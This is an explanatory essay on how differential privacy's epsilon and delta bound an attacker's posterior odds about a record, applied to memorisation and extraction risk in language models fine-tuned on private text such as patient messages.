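# Differential privacy as a bound on posterior odds, and what it says about memorisation in language models trained on private text

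## Differential privacy, language models and odds

A randomised algorithm is differentially private if no single piece of its input data can change the probability of any output by more than a fixed factor, set by a parameter called epsilon (ε). Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for publishing statistics from databases. Engineers now also use it to train language models, because these models sometimes repeat their training text word for word. Epsilon describes the training procedure, but a person whose text was used in training usually wants to know how likely the model is to reproduce it. Working out that probability from epsilon requires Bayes' rule and several assumptions.

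Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model (continues the training of an existing one) on messages between patients and staff so that it can draft replies. One patient, housebound after an operation, has written: "The nurse can let herself in, the code for the key safe is 493027." The patient is invented, but similar projects exist. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-65B on 499,286 pairs of messages and replies from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers first ran the text through software that replaced names and telephone numbers with placeholders. Such software could easily miss an unmarked door code in the middle of a sentence.

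### How private text comes out of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a longer continuation $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ after a prompt $p$ is the product of the single steps, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write it:

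$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose each digit of the code is one token. A model with no information about the code gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so the whole code has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If fine-tuning has raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the whole code has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

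The output also depends on decoding, the rule for picking tokens. Under plain sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probability, so *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats the product as an expected frequency. At 0.53, roughly every second attempt yields the code. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so the code comes out every time or never, which can mislead. If five digits have probability 0.9 and the sixth has 0.45 but ranks second to another digit, greedy decoding never produces the code, while sampling produces it in about 27% of attempts.

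Researchers test for reproduced text by splitting a training passage in two, prompting the model with the first part (the prefix), and checking whether it continues with the second (the suffix). *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) calls this the common way to measure memorisation. The lengths of the two parts are a matter of convention. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model trained under differential privacy from the start, describes a test with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, where an exact match requires all 50 suffix tokens to agree. In the hospital case, the natural prefix is "the code for the key safe is" and the suffix is the six digits. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) likewise splits a text into a public prefix and a secret suffix. This suits the hospital case well because an attacker can probably guess the wording around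 the code and needs only the digits.

A match does not by itself prove that the model memorised anything. In an extreme example from Cooper and colleagues, a capable model asked to repeat a sentence does so as readily whether or not the sentence was in its training data. In a less contrived test, on ten-token suffixes from Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced text from outside its training data about 24% as often as text from inside it. Short passages are often predictable. The hospital's code is an unusually clean test because its six digits are random, so nobody can predict them.

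In the hospital case, whoever has the code can open the patient's front door. Leaks of medical text in general can do more harm. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, continued the training of Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes from American family practices. They then prompted it with what an appointment reminder might contain: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the model's note contained at least 30 consecutive tokens copied from that patient's records. When it reported an abortion or an HIV infection, it was right at least 98% of the time, in test groups where about half the patients had the diagnosis. People can lose a job or their insurance after such disclosures, or be exposed to violence.

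Those figures are probably near the upper end, because Ronaghi and colleagues selected patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left the names in, and trained on the notes three times. Also, 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as "negative for chest pain", which reveals little about anyone. But *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. After fine-tuning on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, the models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information.

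The Korea Times (2021) reported that the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which Scatter Lab had built from private chats, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had written those chats. Lee Luda retrieved its replies from a store of real chat sentences, so the incident illustrates the harm of leaking private text but is not an example of memorisation inside a model.

### Records, neighbours and epsilon

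The record is the piece of training data that the guarantee protects. In the hospital example, a record is one patient message with its reply. The hospital could instead treat everything a patient has written as one record, and the choice matters when a patient has sent the same code twice.

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record, which is commonly defined in one of two ways. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) uses the add/remove version, in which one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) uses the replace-one version, in which the datasets are the same size but one record has different contents. So the hospital's data has an add/remove neighbour without the patient's message, and a replace-one neighbour in which the message gives the code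 as 175530. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under add/remove becomes one of at most 2ε under replace-one. Anyone comparing two published epsilons should first check which version each uses. Che and colleagues need both versions in one paper.

Now let $A$ be the training algorithm. It satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

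$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

The probability is over the randomness of training (which records it samples, what noise it adds), with the data held fixed. Since $D$ and $D'$ are interchangeable, the inequality limits decreases as well as increases. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 2,981 for ε = 8. For example, let $S$ be the set of models that complete the key-safe prefix with 493027 under greedy decoding. If training without the patient's message produces such a model with probability 0.001, then at ε = 2 training with the message produces one with probability at most 0.0074.

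Most guarantees for neural networks have a weaker form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant:

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. *VaultGemma* reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Even a tiny δ deserves some attention, because the leak of a particular code is itself rare.

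Both forms limit only what the patient's own record adds to an attacker's knowledge, so an attacker can still learn about the patient from everyone else's data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith illustrate this with a study of smoking and lung disease. An insurer reads the results and raises premiums for all smokers, including one named Alice, and would have done so whether or not she took part. Similarly, if a hundred other messages show that the hospital's key safes leave the factory with codes beginning with 49, the model may learn that pattern and make this patient's code easier to guess.

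The guarantee extends to everything that anyone later does with the model, a property called post-processing. Suppose an attacker applies some procedure to the released model, such as sending it a million prompts, searching its weights, or fine-tuning it on other text. The procedure yields 493027 exactly when the model belongs to the set of models on which the procedure yields 493027. That set is one of the sets $S$ in the definition, so the inequality already holds for it. If the procedure is random, averaging over its randomness preserves the inequality. Anything computed from the model therefore has the same ε and δ, as long as the computation does not use the protected data again. A drafting tool that looks up a patient's old messages while it writes does use that data, so the guarantee does not cover what it finds. Private fine-tuning also does not protect the text on which the original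 model was trained, which *VaultGemma* gives as a reason for training privately from the beginning.

The standard way to obtain such a guarantee is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues put into its present form. Ordinary training takes a random batch of records, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which to shift the model's weights so that they fit that record better), averages the gradients and takes a small step. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) sets out the two changes that DP-SGD makes. It first clips each record's gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a threshold $C$, so that the message with the code can contribute no more than the limit set for every message. Then it adds Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of σ times $C$, to the sum of the clipped gradients. Since the noisy gradient is private, the updated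 weights are private too, by post-processing, as *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains. Each step weakens the guarantee somewhat, and a calculation called accounting combines the steps into one ε for a chosen δ. For 10,000 steps, each on 1% of the records, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34, while the new accounting of Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training. A published ε is therefore a proven upper limit, and the real influence of a record may be smaller.

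### Odds and Bayes' rule

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the patient's code down to two candidates, 493027 with probability 0.2 and 175530 with probability 0.8. The odds for 493027 are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

The attacker prompts the model with the prefix, and the model outputs 493027. How much this should change the attacker's belief depends on how much more probable that output is if 493027 is the true code. Suppose training on a message with 493027 leads to this output with probability 0.6, and training on a message with 175530 leads to it with probability 0.2 (perhaps because the digits resemble some other number in the data). The output is three times as probable under the first hypothesis, so the odds in favour of 493027 triple, from 1:4 to 3:4. The probability that 493027 is the true code is now 3/7,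 or about 43%, so the other code is still slightly more likely.

This is Bayes' rule. For hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence is $\Pr[H_i \mid E] = \Pr[E \mid H_i]\Pr[H_i] / \Pr[E]$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\Pr[E]$:

$$\frac{\Pr[H_1 \mid E]}{\Pr[H_2 \mid E]} = \frac{\Pr[E \mid H_1]}{\Pr[E \mid H_2]} \times \frac{\Pr[H_1]}{\Pr[H_2]}.$$

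The left side is the posterior odds, the last fraction is the prior odds, and the fraction between them is the likelihood ratio. Kasiviswanathan and Smith apply the same rule to whole datasets. The attacker starts with a belief about every dataset the hospital might hold and reweights each by the probability that training on it would have produced the observed output.

Odds are convenient here because updating on evidence only requires multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but it raises a probability of one in a million to only about three in a million. In the example, the likelihood ratio compares the probability of one output under two datasets that differ in one record, and differential privacy by definition limits this ratio.

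### What a calibrated bound would be

European data protection law already puts the question in terms of probability. Under *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant for every person concerned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation, also treat identifiability as a matter of likelihood. Can a hospital that trains a model with DP-SGD convert its ε into a probability that the model outputs 493027, and would that probability be useful to a regulator or the patient?

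Here, a bound is calibrated if it gives a probability of extraction for a specific text and a specific attacker, and that probability is close enough to observed rates to be informative. "ε = 8" is not calibrated, because it specifies neither a text nor an attacker. Probabilities derived from it may not be calibrated either. If an attacker starts at even odds on whether a patient has HIV, ε = 8 allows those odds to rise by a factor of 2,981, so the bound on the attacker's final confidence is 99.97%, which is correct but too high to be useful.

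*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) still listed the implications of a differential privacy bound for extraction risk as an open question. Che and colleagues have since proved a limit on that risk which depends on the privacy guarantee and on how well the attacker could have guessed the secret beforehand. It is less clear whether such a limit can be close to observed rates. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), Hu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of Llama-2-7b on profiles of invented authors, each profile in several paraphrases, and asked the models which genre each author writes in. In one comparison, all the copies had the same guarantee, with ε = 8, and differed only in batch size, number of steps and learning rate. Some gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors and others for hardly any, so no figure computed from ε and δ alone can be close to both results.

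## How epsilon limits the change in an adversary's odds

The conversion from ε to a probability starts with an informed adversary, who knows the training algorithm and every record but one, and has a prior over the missing record. In the hospital case, this attacker has read every other message, knows the patient's sentence about the key safe, and is unsure only of the six digits. Such an attacker hardly exists in practice, but the assumption greatly simplifies the problem, because any two candidate codes correspond to two datasets that differ in one record.

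### The derivation

Write $z$ for the records that the attacker knows, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for two versions of the missing one, say the message with 493027 and the message with 175530. The attacker gives them prior probabilities $\pi(r_1)$ and $\pi(r_2)$. The hospital trains and releases a model $\theta$. Since the attacker knows the algorithm, they can in principle work out how probable $\theta$ was under each version, and Bayes' rule gives

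$$\frac{\Pr[r_1 \mid \theta]}{\Pr[r_2 \mid \theta]} = \frac{\Pr[A(z, r_1) = \theta]}{\Pr[A(z, r_2) = \theta]} \times \frac{\pi(r_1)}{\pi(r_2)}.$$

The datasets $(z, r_1)$ and $(z, r_2)$ are replace-one neighbours. The definition of pure differential privacy holds for every set of models, including the set that contains only $\theta$, so

$$\Pr[A(z, r_1) = \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(z, r_2) = \theta].$$

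The likelihood ratio is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Exchanging the two datasets gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the ratio is also at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$. Putting both limits into Bayes' rule yields

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \, \frac{\pi(r_1)}{\pi(r_2)} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[r_1 \mid \theta]}{\Pr[r_2 \mid \theta]} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, \frac{\pi(r_1)}{\pi(r_2)}.$$

If the weights are continuous numbers, each exact model has probability zero, so densities replace probabilities. Bailie and Gong (2023) prove in *Differential Privacy* that the densities obey the same limits. The explanatory post *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* describes the likelihood ratio as the predictive power of one dataset over another. On that reading, ε limits how much better the true dataset predicts the released model than a neighbouring dataset does.

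In the earlier example, the model's output was three times as probable under 493027 as under 175530. At ε = 1 no output can have a ratio above 2.72, so a procedure that produced a ratio of three would not satisfy the guarantee. An attacker who starts at odds of 1:4 can reach at most 2.72:4, a probability of about 40%.

The proof uses no property of the prior. The attacker may be well informed about the code or badly mistaken, and the same factor applies. It also applies to every model that training could produce, including a very unlucky one. The lower limit matters too, since it means that no release can rule out a code that the attacker considered possible. (This is for pure differential privacy. The δ in a DP-SGD guarantee permits exceptions.)

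A published ε applies directly only when the attacker's two hypotheses describe datasets that the definition treats as neighbours. An attacker who wants to know whether the message was in the training data compares a dataset with the message and one without it, so an add/remove ε applies directly. An attacker choosing between two codes compares datasets that differ by a replacement, which is one removal and one addition. If the hospital publishes an add/remove ε of 1, the odds between two codes can therefore move by a factor of up to $e^2$, or 7.4.

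### From odds to probabilities

Let $p$ be the prior probability of some hypothesis about the record, so that its prior odds are $p/(1-p)$. Multiplying these by $e^{\varepsilon}$ or $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and converting back gives the range for the posterior probability $p'$:

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{\varepsilon}} \;\le\; p' \;\le\; \frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

The alternative can be one other code or a mixture of all the other codes, because if each code's likelihood is within the limits, their average is too. The ceilings are as follows.

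| Prior probability | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 5.2% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% | 97% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% | 65% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, illustrate the table's small values of ε with a staff survey. Employees answer yes or no when asked if they feel supported by their manager, and the manager sees noisy totals. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee answered no, a release with ε = 0.1 keeps that belief between 48% and 52%. Kazan and colleagues also prove the converse, that an algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy if an informed adversary's posterior stays within the range above for every database, target and prior.

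Critics of differential privacy have objected that a limit on ratios measures the wrong thing. A person whose risk rises from one in a million to three in a million may not care, while a rise from 30% to 55% is serious. The range above answers part of this objection, because it also limits the absolute change. Kazan and colleagues show that the increase is largest when the prior is $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon/2})$, and that it then equals

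$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon/2} + 1}.$$

At ε = 1, the largest rise in the attacker's confidence that the guarantee allows is from 38% to 62%. At ε = 8, it is from 1.8% to 98.2%. So at ε = 8 the guarantee gives the least protection to people about whom the attacker had only a faint suspicion, and a 1% prior is close to the worst case.

No proof can lower these ceilings without more information about the algorithm, because randomised response reaches them. This old survey technique flips each person's yes or no with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ before publication, so the published answer is exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as probable if it is true as if it is false. At ε = 8 it publishes the true answer 99.97% of the time, and an attacker who gave "yes" a 1% probability beforehand raises that to 97% after seeing a published "yes". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics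 for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about statistical tables, that the worst case belongs to a mechanism that uses its entire privacy budget to expose one person. Training a language model with DP-SGD is not designed to do that, so the odds probably move much less than the ceilings allow, but ε alone cannot establish how much less.

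Repeated releases loosen the limit. If the hospital retrains its model every quarter on the same records with ε = 1 each time, the attacker's posterior after one model becomes the prior for the next. The factors multiply, so four models can change the odds by a factor of up to $e^4$, or about 55. A 1% suspicion can then reach 36%. In Bayesian terms, this is the basic composition rule, under which the epsilons of separate releases add up.

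### What "any prior" covers

Gong and Meng (2020) state a closely related result in *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure*: for "every prior probability" an analyst holds about a record, the posterior probability lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the prior. Their proof applies the definition of differential privacy to the probability of the output given one record's value, but the definition compares complete datasets. This step is valid if the attacker knows the other records, or if those records are independent of the one in question, but both conditions are missing from the theorem.

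To see why it needs one, suppose that the attacker does not know $z$ and has only beliefs about it. These beliefs may depend on the missing record, so write them as $\Pr[z \mid r_1]$ and $\Pr[z \mid r_2]$. The likelihood ratio becomes a ratio of averages:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\sum_z \Pr[z \mid r_1] \, \Pr[A(z, r_1) = \theta]}{\sum_z \Pr[z \mid r_2] \, \Pr[A(z, r_2) = \theta]}.$$

If the record is independent of the rest, $\Pr[z \mid r_1]$ and $\Pr[z \mid r_2]$ are equal for every $z$. Each term in the numerator is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the matching term in the denominator, so the ratio of the sums is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and the earlier proof still holds.

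If the record is not independent of the rest, the terms no longer match. Differential privacy still allows $A(z, r_2)$ to replace $A(z, r_1)$ in the top sum at the cost of a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, which leaves

$$\Lambda \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{\sum_z \Pr[z \mid r_1] \, \Pr[A(z, r_2) = \theta]}{\sum_z \Pr[z \mid r_2] \, \Pr[A(z, r_2) = \theta]}.$$

The numerator and denominator of the remaining fraction contain the same training runs, weighted differently. The fraction measures how much better the model fits the other records that the attacker expects alongside $r_1$ than those expected alongside $r_2$. The proof fails at this step because this evidence comes from other people's data, which the limit on a single record's influence does not bound.

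The likelihood ratio can be very large even when ε is small. Suppose one of two firms fitted every key safe in the district. One firm's codes all begin with 49 and the other's all begin with 17, and the attacker thinks the firms equally likely. The hospital publishes only the number of messages with a code beginning with 49, plus Laplace noise (random noise whose density falls off exponentially) of scale 1/ε. There are 101 messages with a code, including the patient's, so the true count is either 101 or 0. If the published number is 101 or more, the likelihood ratio is $e^{101\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.1, which is a strict guarantee, that is about 24,000, and the attacker becomes almost certain that the patient's code begins with 49. Without the patient's message, the ratio would still have been $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

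Bailie and Gong give a limit for such cases. Whatever the prior, the attacker's probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d}$, where $d$ is the largest number of records in which two datasets the attacker considers plausible can differ. If the attacker knows all records but one, $d$ is 1, which gives the result for the informed adversary. In the key-safe example, $d$ is 101. For a dataset as large as the 499,286 Vanderbilt message pairs, $d$ could be in the hundreds of thousands if the attacker has few firm beliefs, and the limit would be useless. Bailie and Gong concede that their limits are often wide, but they use a noisy count like the hospital's to show that no narrower limit holds in general.

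A limit on what the informed adversary can learn does not necessarily hold for attackers who know less, even though the informed adversary sounds like the worst case. An attacker who has read the other hundred messages already knows that the codes begin with 49 and learns nothing new from the count, whereas an attacker who has read none of them learns a great deal. For this reason, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, call the informed adversary's usual name, the "strong adversary", misleading.

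In one example, a mother and son, Ada and Byron, consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's status depends partly on Ada's, so information about Ada reaches the published result through both records. Changing Ada's status can change the result by up to twice what ε allows for a single record. At ε = 1, an adversary's odds about her can change by a factor of up to 7.4 instead of 2.7.

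Whether records are independent depends on the secret. Six random digits that occur in one message are about as independent of other records as text can be. Diagnoses are less independent, and Kazan and colleagues mention contagious disease as a case where independence is not a reasonable assumption. If an attacker learns from the model that half of a village wrote to the hospital about the same infection in March, they also learn something about every resident, including those who never wrote.

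### Why no useful release satisfies every prior

The smoking study of Kasiviswanathan and Smith shows the same failure in a case that few people would call a privacy breach. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the study raises the insurer's estimate of Alice's risk of lung disease from 5% to 20%, and would have raised it about as much without her record. A small ε cannot account for a change that large. A historical example is the first Cancer Prevention Study, which ended in 1972. As Kifer and colleagues point out, its findings support an unwelcome inference about any chain smoker born since then, even though the study could not have included their data.

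No algorithm can remove this problem, as Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. They start from the statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 goal that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. In their example, a database gives the average heights of women by nationality, and an attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little on its own, but an attacker with access to the database can use it to work out her exact height, whether or not she is in the database.

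The proof generalises this. A release is useful only if its readers learn something they could not have predicted. Suppose that the hospital's release reliably reveals an unguessable six-digit figure, 208461. Someone who knows both this figure and the patient's code, 493027, adds them digit by digit, without carrying, and gives the attacker the result, 691488. The attacker learns nothing from 691488 alone, because every code remains equally likely. Once the release is out, the attacker subtracts 208461 in the same way and has the code. Dwork and Naor extend the argument to other kinds of secrets and figures, using a cryptographic tool that extracts nearly uniform random bits from any quantity that is hard enough to guess. A further tool, which tolerates errors, lets the attack work even when noise makes the released figures slightly wrong.

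Dwork and Naor call this attacker arguably contrived, and nobody is likely to meet one. The result matters because it rules out a guarantee for all priors. They write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself." The result is also consistent with the derivation above. An attacker who holds the number 691488 believes that each possible code goes with exactly one value of the released figure. Even though the code was random, the patient's record and the rest of the data are perfectly correlated for that attacker, so the independence condition fails.

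### Beliefs with the record and without it

A different comparison does give a bound that holds for every prior. It compares the attacker's beliefs after two releases, one from training on the real data and one from training without the patient's record, rather than the beliefs before and after a single release. Kasiviswanathan and Smith formalise this comparison, building on an idea of Dwork and Frank McSherry.

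Let $x$ be a complete dataset and $b[x]$ the attacker's prior probability for it, with any correlations between records. Let $x_{-i}$ be the same dataset with person $i$'s record replaced by a fixed default, such as a blank message. After seeing a model $\theta$ from ordinary training, the attacker believes

$$\bar b_0[x \mid \theta] = \frac{\Pr[A(x) = \theta] \, b[x]}{\sum_y \Pr[A(y) = \theta] \, b[y]}.$$

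In the hypothetical case the attacker sees the same model, knows that person $i$'s record was blanked out, and believes

$$\bar b_i[x \mid \theta] = \frac{\Pr[A(x_{-i}) = \theta] \, b[x]}{\sum_y \Pr[A(y_{-i}) = \theta] \, b[y]}.$$

The paper words its theorem in two ways, once for ε-differential privacy and once for ε/2-differential privacy, and the proof is for ε/2. Under ε/2-differential privacy, $\Pr[A(y) = \theta]$ is within a factor $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ of $\Pr[A(y_{-i}) = \theta]$ for every dataset $y$. Going from the hypothetical belief to the real one therefore changes the numerator by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. It changes each term in the denominator by at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ as well, and so also their sum. In the worst case the two changes push in opposite directions, which gives

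$$e^{-\varepsilon} \, \bar b_i[x \mid \theta] \;\le\; \bar b_0[x \mid \theta] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \, \bar b_i[x \mid \theta].$$

For an algorithm with a stated parameter of 1, the factor is therefore $e^2$. The same factor applies to the probability of any statement about the data, because that probability is the sum of the probabilities of the datasets for which the statement is true. The bound holds even when records are correlated, because both formulas use the same prior $b$, so whatever the attacker can infer from other people's records appears in both beliefs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith also prove a rough converse, that if the two beliefs are always close, the algorithm must be differentially private, with a somewhat larger parameter.

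In the smoking example, suppose the insurer would put Alice's risk at 20% after a study in which her record was blank. If the study is 0.05-differentially private, the insurer's estimate with her real record would be between 18.1% and 22.1%. The key-safe count is similar. The attacker's probability for a code beginning with 49 rises from 50% to 99.996% with the patient's message in the data, and to 99.995% with the message blanked out.

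Kifer and colleagues improve the constant by replacing the default record in the hypothetical case with a random one, drawn from what the attacker would believe about the person after seeing everyone else's records. The two denominators are then equal and cancel, so only the change in the numerator remains. Under ε-differential privacy, the real and hypothetical beliefs therefore differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, for every prior and every output.

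### Which comparison means privacy

Tschantz and colleagues describe a disagreement over what differential privacy is supposed to protect, although all sides agree on the mathematics. Researchers close to the inventors of differential privacy stress that people are no worse off for contributing their data. A second group wants an attacker to learn nothing sensitive about the contributors from the release. Differential privacy ensures this only under certain conditions, so several papers have asserted that it "assumes" independent records or an informed adversary.

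Kifer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, argue that comparing the prior with the posterior is a poor way to define a privacy breach. The difference can be arbitrarily large unless someone restricts the priors, and statisticians will never agree on which priors to allow. Even if they did, later facts could produce a prior that nobody had considered. More importantly, by this definition, the discovery that smoking causes cancer violates every smoker's privacy, yet such discoveries are the purpose of publishing data. In their view, an unwelcome inference is a breach only if the use of the person's own record caused it.

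Tschantz and colleagues reach a similar position through the theory of causation. If an experimenter changed one entry in the dataset and left the others alone, ε would limit the effect on the output, without any assumption about how records are related. Learning an entry's value, by contrast, also changes what one should expect of the other entries. They conclude that differential privacy limits causation and not correlation. They connect this to McSherry's distinction between secrets from a person, which the person supplied, and secrets about a person, which others may be able to infer.

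Gong and Meng value the prior-to-posterior reading because it links the promise of differential privacy directly to the risk of disclosure after a release. Bailie and Gong add that it needs no imaginary second dataset and that it fits the older statistical literature on disclosure risk, which concerns what an intruder can find out. Their theorem also weakens the complaint that this reading needs restrictions on priors, because the limit exists for any prior, and its size depends on how much the attacker already knows about the dataset. They conclude from this that a limit on what an attacker can infer from the data equally limits what an honest scientist can infer.

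Under Pufferfish privacy, described in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026), the designer lists the secrets to protect and the priors an attacker may hold. For every listed prior, the posterior odds between two secrets are at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the prior odds. The list can include priors under which records are correlated. However, composition is no longer guaranteed, so two releases that each satisfy the definition may not together satisfy it at the sum of their epsilons.

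Kifer and colleagues seem right about blame. If a model trained without the patient's message would have revealed the code anyway, the hospital did the patient little harm by including it. But the patient and the regulator also want to know how likely the code is to get out, and they can't learn that from a limit on the difference between two beliefs. If an attacker would be 50% confident of the code from other people's messages alone, then under a guarantee of ε = 1 they could still be up to about 82% confident once the patient's own message is included.

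For a secret like the door code, the two readings agree. Kifer and colleagues show that when the attacker knows all the other records, the attacker's belief after their hypothetical release equals the prior, because an output that does not depend on the patient's record gives this attacker no new information about it. The same is true when the code is independent of the other records. For text that other records help to predict, such as a common diagnosis or a stock phrase, the readings differ. Any calculation of the probability of extraction must then start from how well the attacker could guess the text using a model trained without the record.

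## What delta and the full trade-off curve add

The proof that an attacker's odds change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ requires pure differential privacy, which DP-SGD does not provide because its noise is Gaussian. Suppose the patient's message shifts one number in a gradient by $\Delta$, and the noise has standard deviation $s$. If the noisy number is $v$ above the value it would have without the message or the noise, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $(2v\Delta - \Delta^2)/2s^2$. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so $v$ and the ratio can be arbitrarily large, and no ε covers every case. Very large values are extremely rare, and the guarantee allows for them through δ.

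### What δ permits

At worst, δ is the probability of a complete leak. The hospital could train its model without the patient's message but, with probability δ, post the message on its website. The message's content changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ, so this procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0. If the message appears, the odds for 493027 against any other code become infinite.

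Kifer and colleagues mention a second procedure of this kind, which picks one record at random and publishes it. Applied to the 499,286 message pairs from Vanderbilt, it would publish any given pair with a probability of about two in a million. It therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, yet every release exposes somebody. For this reason, researchers often recommend a δ far below one divided by the number of records.

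Gaussian noise never causes an infinite ratio, since every output remains possible with or without the message, so δ has a milder meaning for DP-SGD. It limits the excess $\Pr[A(D) \in S] - e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D') \in S]$, which can be tiny even when the set $S$ is very probable. Kifer and colleagues warn against reading δ as the probability that the odds change by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. For example, randomised response with its parameter at 2 + 10⁻¹⁰ satisfies the definition with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, but every answer it publishes changes the odds by a factor slightly greater than $e^2$.

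### Choosing δ small enough

Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that (ε, δ)-differential privacy still limits what an attacker can infer if δ is below about $\varepsilon^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. Their result concerns the attacker's beliefs after training with a person's record and after training with that record blanked out. The exact condition is $\delta < (1-e^{-\varepsilon})^2/n$. Under it, the two beliefs about any statement differ by at most

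$$e^{3\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\sqrt{n\delta},$$

for everyone in the dataset at once, except with probability at most $4\sqrt{n\delta}$.

For the Vanderbilt data and ε = 0.1, δ must be below 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the theorem limits the difference to 36 percentage points, with a failure probability of up to 2.8%. Most of that probability comes from covering all 499,286 records together. For a single patient chosen in advance, the proof bounds the failure probability by $4\sqrt{\delta/n}$, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

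The theorem is of little use at the values of ε that language models usually have. Once ε exceeds about 0.23, the permitted difference is more than 100 percentage points, so the theorem sets no limit. The proof also gives a bound on ratios, but at ε = 2 it allows a factor of $e^6$, or about 403. The condition is therefore sensible advice for choosing δ, but it doesn't give the patient a useful bound.

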